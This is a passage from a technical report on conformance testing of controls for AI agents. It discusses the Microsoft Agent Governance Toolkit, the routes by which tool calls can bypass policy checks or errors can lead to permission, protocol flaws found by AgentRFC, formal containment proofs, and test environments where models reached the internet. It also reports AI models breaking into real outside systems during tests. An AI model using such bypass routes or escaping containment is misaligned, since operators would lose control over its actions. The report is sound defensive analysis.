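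Nobody has measured how much the conflict of interest affects the results. Certification bodies could find out by paying a second laboratory to examine a random sample of certified products and publish its findings. Janovsky and colleagues recommend automating some of the tests and publishing them with their results, which would be cheaper and would let outsiders repeat the tests.

Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who found a vulnerability in a product that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 for products at the third of Common Criteria's seven assurance levels and $100,000 for those at the fourth. This would give independent researchers a reason to examine products that only the supplier's chosen laboratory had seen, and to look beyond the prescribed tests.

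## Conformance suites for controls on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, querying databases or making payments. Developers usually build agents on a framework such as LangChain or AutoGen, which passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Several products now check each request against the operator's rules and allow or refuse it before the tool runs. This check is a gate like the one in the earlier sections, but it has an enormous number of possible requests instead of two inputs.

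Microsoft released one such product, the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, it intercepts every action before execution and connects to the extension points that frameworks already provide, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents. The toolkit has its own conformance suite, for which a third-party summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, counts 992 tests for ten specifications. These include 68 tests for the policy engine, which makes the decisions, and 152 for the adapters that connect the toolkit to frameworks.

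Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* presents a conformance claim as the answer to buyers and auditors who want proof that an agent was governed. Its three levels are Baseline, Standard and Advanced. The first Baseline requirement is a no-bypass property: "Every tool call intercepted before execution; bypass paths forbidden". Baseline also requires denial when evaluating a policy produces an error. Standard also forbids "ungoverned tool paths" to tools reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools.

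### The tests behind "bypass paths forbidden"

For each requirement, the conformance page cites a section of a specification. The no-bypass requirement cites section 10 of Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), and the page's sample output includes a test named `test_pre_execution_interception_mandatory`. Section 10 defines the format of requests and answers and the order of four checks: whether the policy requires human approval, whether the tool is on the allowed list, whether the arguments contain a blocked pattern, and whether the agent has reached its call limit. A test based on this section can send a request to the interceptor and compare the answer with the policy. But the section does not require every request to reach the interceptor, so such a test would not check for requests that bypass it.

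The closest requirement elsewhere in the specification is that adapters must enforce the policy "on every governed agent action". If an action counts as governed only when it passes through an adapter, an action that bypasses the adapter does not violate this requirement.

The adapters mostly determine whether requests reach the interceptor. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) lists 16 subjects that conformance tests must cover, including a refusal for each type of check, stopping a chain of interceptors at the first refusal, the format of health reports, and warnings about outdated methods. The list omits complete interception. It also omits denial when the policy evaluator fails, although the contract requires that denial.

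Every adapter must have a `wrap` method that adds the checks to an agent and an `unwrap` method that returns the original agent without them. One of the listed tests must confirm that the two methods undo each other. Developers have good reasons to want `unwrap`, but any application code that can call it can bypass the checks, so this test confirms that a bypass works.

The contract also permits gaps in particular frameworks. The recommended adapter for smolagents, a Hugging Face framework, runs its checks "after each agent step", so a forbidden payment could go out before the adapter examined it, as in the mutant that pays first and refuses afterwards. An older method checks each tool before it runs, but Microsoft has deprecated it. The AutoGen adapter skips its tool-specific checks and scans only message content if it cannot import the class that represents tool calls. To find either gap,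 a tester would have to run a real agent on the framework and observe the tool itself.

The remaining part of each claim is similar for several of the toolkit's requirements:

| Requirement | What a test can do | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call intercepted | Send a forbidden call to the interceptor and check for a refusal | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
| Same input and policy, same decision | Evaluate a request repeatedly and compare the decisions | Other requests, and differences that appear only after more repetitions |
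| Tamper-evident log | Alter a record and check that verification fails | Actions that never produced a record |
| Errors lead to denial | Make the evaluator fail and check for a refusal | Kinds of failure that the tester did not cause |
| Policy applied to every MCP call | Send calls through the toolkit's MCP gateway | Tools that the agent can reach without the gateway |

The log is the easiest of these to overestimate, because its hash chain can verify even when actions are missing. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change to a record breaks the chain. But an action that bypasses the interceptor is never recorded, so it leaves no gap in the chain.

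A better test of the no-bypass requirement would give each tool its own call counter, outside the toolkit. The tester would run the agent on many tasks and compare the counters with the toolkit's log. Any call that appears only on a counter is a violation. This would catch unlogged calls to known tools, but not calls through a tool or network route that has no counter.

### When an error leads to permission

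The rule that errors lead to denial looks easier to test, because a tester can cause an error and check whether the system denies the action. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), which records the design decision, explains that if a system allowed actions on error, an attacker who could trigger errors could get past every check. The rule covers timeouts in external policy engines and has no setting to turn it off.

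The policy engine's specification contradicts itself on this case. Its section on failures requires denial when communication with an external engine fails, but its section on external engines requires the toolkit to skip an engine that returns an error message and try the next one. If all of them return errors, the toolkit must apply the default action, which is to allow unless the operator changes it.

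Suppose an operator keeps the rule "refuse payments without approval" in an external engine, and that engine times out. If the connecting software raises an exception, the toolkit refuses the payment. If the connecting software catches the timeout and returns an error message, the toolkit skips the engine, finds no matching rule and allows the payment. A test that raises an exception would pass whichever way the connecting software handles timeouts. A separate test that returns an error would reveal the problem, but only if its author took the expected answer from the section on failures rather than the section on external engines.

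Other actions are allowed without any error. Microsoft requires a condition to count as false if it refers to a field missing from the request. A rule that denies payments above 1,000 euros therefore does not match if the adapter fails to supply the amount, and the default action applies. If nobody has loaded a policy, everything is allowed. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that a dashboard can show an agent as "governed" even then, and recommends a strict mode that denies whatever the rules do not explicitly permit. That setting would prevent most of these cases, so a claim of conformance is much more informative if it states the default action.

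The conformance page and the specification also list different possible decisions. The page permits exactly five: allow, deny, modify, step up (ask for further authorisation) and defer. The section of the specification it cites defines allow, deny, audit and block. A product cannot follow both texts literally, and a pass shows only that it matches the one the test writers used.

### What a claimant has to show

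To claim conformance, a supplier runs the suite for its level and submits a link to a run in which every test passed. It must also name a contact and have at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation. At the Advanced level, it must add evidence from secure hardware. No independent laboratory is involved, and suppliers can show their results privately to the project's maintainers.

The instructions on the page install Microsoft's own packages and run the tests stored alongside them, but include no step for connecting the tests to the supplier's agent. A supplier who follows them will confirm only that Microsoft's code works on the supplier's computer, which is almost no evidence about the supplier's application. A buyer assessing a claim about the application should ask which program the tests called. The suite is also public, so a coding agent could tune a new implementation to it,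 with the risks described earlier.

Some of the listed claims also have less evidence than their level requires. The Standard level covers six specifications, including those for the audit log, the MCP gateway and the adapters. Microsoft lists its .NET version as Standard, but the tests listed for it cover only the policy engine and identity. The entry names no test for the rule against ungoverned MCP paths, which applies at this level.

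The page also matches the levels to laws and standards. For example, it pairs Baseline with the risk-management and logging articles of the EU's AI Act, and Standard with the article on human oversight. Microsoft calls this table "indicative" and leaves it to each customer's lawyers to decide what is sufficient. The entry on human oversight relies on the step-up and defer decisions, which are missing from the section of the specification that the page cites for them.

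Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) reports that the toolkit meets 25 out of 25 requirements in a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It describes this as an internal self-assessment, not a certification. The perfect score includes partial results, since five of the first 15 requirements counted as met are marked as partial.

### A check inside the application

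The toolkit works inside the application, and Microsoft says it does not isolate an agent at the level of the operating system or the hardware. Microsoft recommends containers and network restrictions for that. If the rules allow an agent to run Python code, the toolkit checks the call that runs the code, but the code could then open a network connection or start another program without a further check. AgentSpy records requests to the operating system, so it could record these actions.

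Microsoft also says the checks run "in the same process" as the agent when developers use its Agent Framework. This affects whether the checks are tamper-proof as well as whether they are always invoked. The specification acknowledges that a compromised agent in the same process could alter the information the policy engine bases its decision on, and recommends a separate process or signed data where security matters most.

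Even intercepting every call would not prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read a database and post messages could publish the customer list. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* confirms that the toolkit evaluates each call separately and does not yet relate calls to one another.

The check can instead run on the server that owns the data. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) specifies a gateway of this kind and ten invariants that conformance suites can test, such as refusing every request that no rule allows. It assumes that the gateway is the only entry point reachable from outside, and that the agent cannot connect directly to the application's database. These are still no-bypass assumptions, but an operator can test them from the agent's machine by trying to connect to the database, which is much easier than listing every way Python code could avoid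 a check in its own process.

### AgentConform and faults in the protocols

Because a conformance suite inherits the flaws of its protocol, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, checked the protocols before testing software that implements them. They examined five protocols, including MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Their tool, AgentConform, works as follows:

1. Extract every statement in the protocol's documents that affects behaviour or trust, and record whether it is mandatory, recommended or optional. For MCP, this produced 37 statements from eight documents.
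2. Convert them into a TLA+ model with separate actions for the protocol, its surroundings and an attacker, who can for example hide instructions in a tool's output.
3. Use the model checker TLC to check each of 11 security principles separately, so that one violation does not hide another.
4. Replay the counterexamples as tests on real software.

The principles include explicit consent before sensitive operations, a log record for every operation, and a rule that an agent cannot delegate powers it does not have. Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations in a table of five protocols and 11 principles. Not all of these violations break the protocols' own rules, because many of the principles require more than the protocols do. MCP requires servers to sanitize tool output, and the official MCP library does not do this, so it breaks a mandatory rule. A2A sets no limits on delegation, so an agent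 that passes on excessive powers still conforms.

If a protocol omits a safeguard, the model normally omits it too, and the checker should find a violation. The total of 33 therefore mostly measures how far the protocols fall short of the researchers' list. Zheng and Zhang also report that one protocol failed four of seven "checked" principles, so they may not have checked all 55 combinations. Their models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a principle with no violation could still fail in a larger system.

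The researchers ran 42 tests on official libraries for two of the protocols and on reference servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations in real software, but do not say how many tests did so because they are still disclosing some findings to developers. Instead of observing behaviour, some tests for MCP checked the source code for missing safeguards, which a laboratory under the OSI rules could not have done.

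Their most useful result for no-bypass claims comes from five models in which two protocols, or two copies of one, share a connecting component such as a proxy. The models violated 20 of their 21 invariants. In one case, a sensitive operation requires consent under one protocol, but an agent can route it through another protocol that has no consent step. In another, a client connects to a server that forwards its requests to a second server, and text injected at the second server reaches the client unchecked. This arrangement is the most widely deployed of the five modeled, and all five of its invariants failed.

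Analysing each protocol separately could not have found these violations, because the invariants concern what crosses the connection. For the same reason, two products can each pass the suite for their own protocol and still create a bypass when connected. The composed system needs its own tests, starting with the route through the protocol that has fewer checks. The figure of 20 out of 21 is weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because the researchers chose the combinations and modelled the connection as having no safeguards of its own.

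### What Containment Verification proves

A proof can cover every request a model might make. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved such a result for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. They treated the model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type, so the proof does not depend on whether the model is honest, well trained or competent. The proof of the gate likewise covered both `approve` and `run` in every state.

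Write s for the state before a step, a for the action that the model requests, e for the external event that follows, and s′ for the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′). If the agent requests a forbidden file, for instance, the policy is satisfied only if e is "no effect". The proof compares an abstract specification with a more detailed model of the program:

1. In the specification, every step satisfies its policy, whichever action the model requests.
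2. The program's starting state corresponds to the specification's.
3. For every step the program can take from a corresponding state, the specification has a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the two end in corresponding states.
4. If the specification's step satisfies its policy, so does the program's.

A machine-checked proof, written in Dafny, establishes by induction that every step of the program satisfies the policy. The proof covers three rules: the agent reads only files inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny's compiler then translates the verified program into Python. Pérez-Acle's theorem does not rule out such a proof about a single program.

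Moon and Varshney's main assumption, which they call *effect exclusivity*, is that every external effect available to the agent must pass through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover direct Python calls, open network access or faults in the operating system. Like Ray's theorem about gates, it therefore assumes that the check receives every action, which is the toolkit's no-bypass requirement. Moon and Varshney recommend combining the verified program with a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can reach.

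The proof is also useful only if the policy restricts the agent enough. If the approved list contains a tool that can run any shell command, for example, the proof guarantees only that the agent used an approved tool. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and a framework with dozens would need a longer proof.

Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and three automatic checks tried to reject specifications that were too weak. One of the two sample agents retrieves documents, and its effects did not fit the researchers' template. When the model writing the specification could see the program's code, it left the relevant field empty. The safety rule for that field was then always true, like the assertion in Chapar that could never fail, and all three checks passed. When the model could not see the code, it used the field to stand for the agent's effect, which gave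 the rule some content.

### How many requirements a program can enforce

Both the toolkit and the proof need rules that a program can evaluate. Many safety tests for agents have no such rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and sorted them by the requirements they state:

| Requirements stated | Benchmarks | Share |
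|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| General goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" | 19 | 24% |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

A benchmark with no stated requirements can still reveal dangerous behaviour, but passing it establishes conformity only to its own examples. In one benchmark, Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. To pass, the agent had to answer one and refuse the other as a breach of privacy, so no consistent rule would pass both tests.

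The researchers then examined three sets of rules for agents with narrow jobs in customer service, in-car voice assistance and medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The overall figure depends heavily on the medical rules, which the researchers generated with language models because the medical benchmark had none. A program could enforce 60% of those, compared with 86% of the rules written by the other two benchmarks' designers. None of these percentages applies to general-purpose agents, whose rules are much harder to list in advance.

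Some of the remaining requirements depend on interpretation. An airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block compensation until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". That rule is testable, but an agent that follows it would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

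In the customer-service benchmark, agents could cancel a flight that had already taken off, because the rule against it was only in their instructions. Checking the flight's status in the cancellation tool would protect against every caller, including one that has bypassed the agent's framework. According to Hong and colleagues, agents broke code-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in the instructions. Enforcing the rules in code removed a large class of these violations without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed.

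### Test environments that were not isolated

Checks inside tools cannot protect systems that belong to somebody else. To protect those systems, the operator relies on isolation, which depends on another no-bypass claim, that no route leads from the agent to the outside world. In 2026, this claim was false in several test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

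Similar incidents occurred at other companies, including Google. Waxell's *AI Agent Governance Testing* argues that in Google's case the test of the model's abilities worked as designed, and that the failure lay in an assumption about the environment that nobody had tested the way they would test a firewall rule. Waxell is a vendor in this field and has an interest in the conclusion, but the distinction is sound, because successful tests of what an agent does in an environment, however many, are no evidence that the environment is closed.

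A basic negative test of isolation is easy to run. Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to contact a server that the tester controls, by every route the tester can list, such as direct connections, name lookups, proxies and software download services. The tester watches the server as well as the program's error messages, since a request may get out even if no reply comes back. If even one request reaches the server, the environment is not isolated. The tester has to repeat the test after every configuration change.

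OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. It made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access. A capable model may find routes that a tester didn't list, and continual testing can catch gaps opened by later changes.

If such a model finds no way out, it may not have been capable enough or searched hard enough. Testers can check this the way they do with mutants, by opening one route to a harmless server in a separate copy of the environment and seeing whether the model finds it. If the model misses routes like that one, its failure to escape the real environment is weak evidence that the environment is closed.
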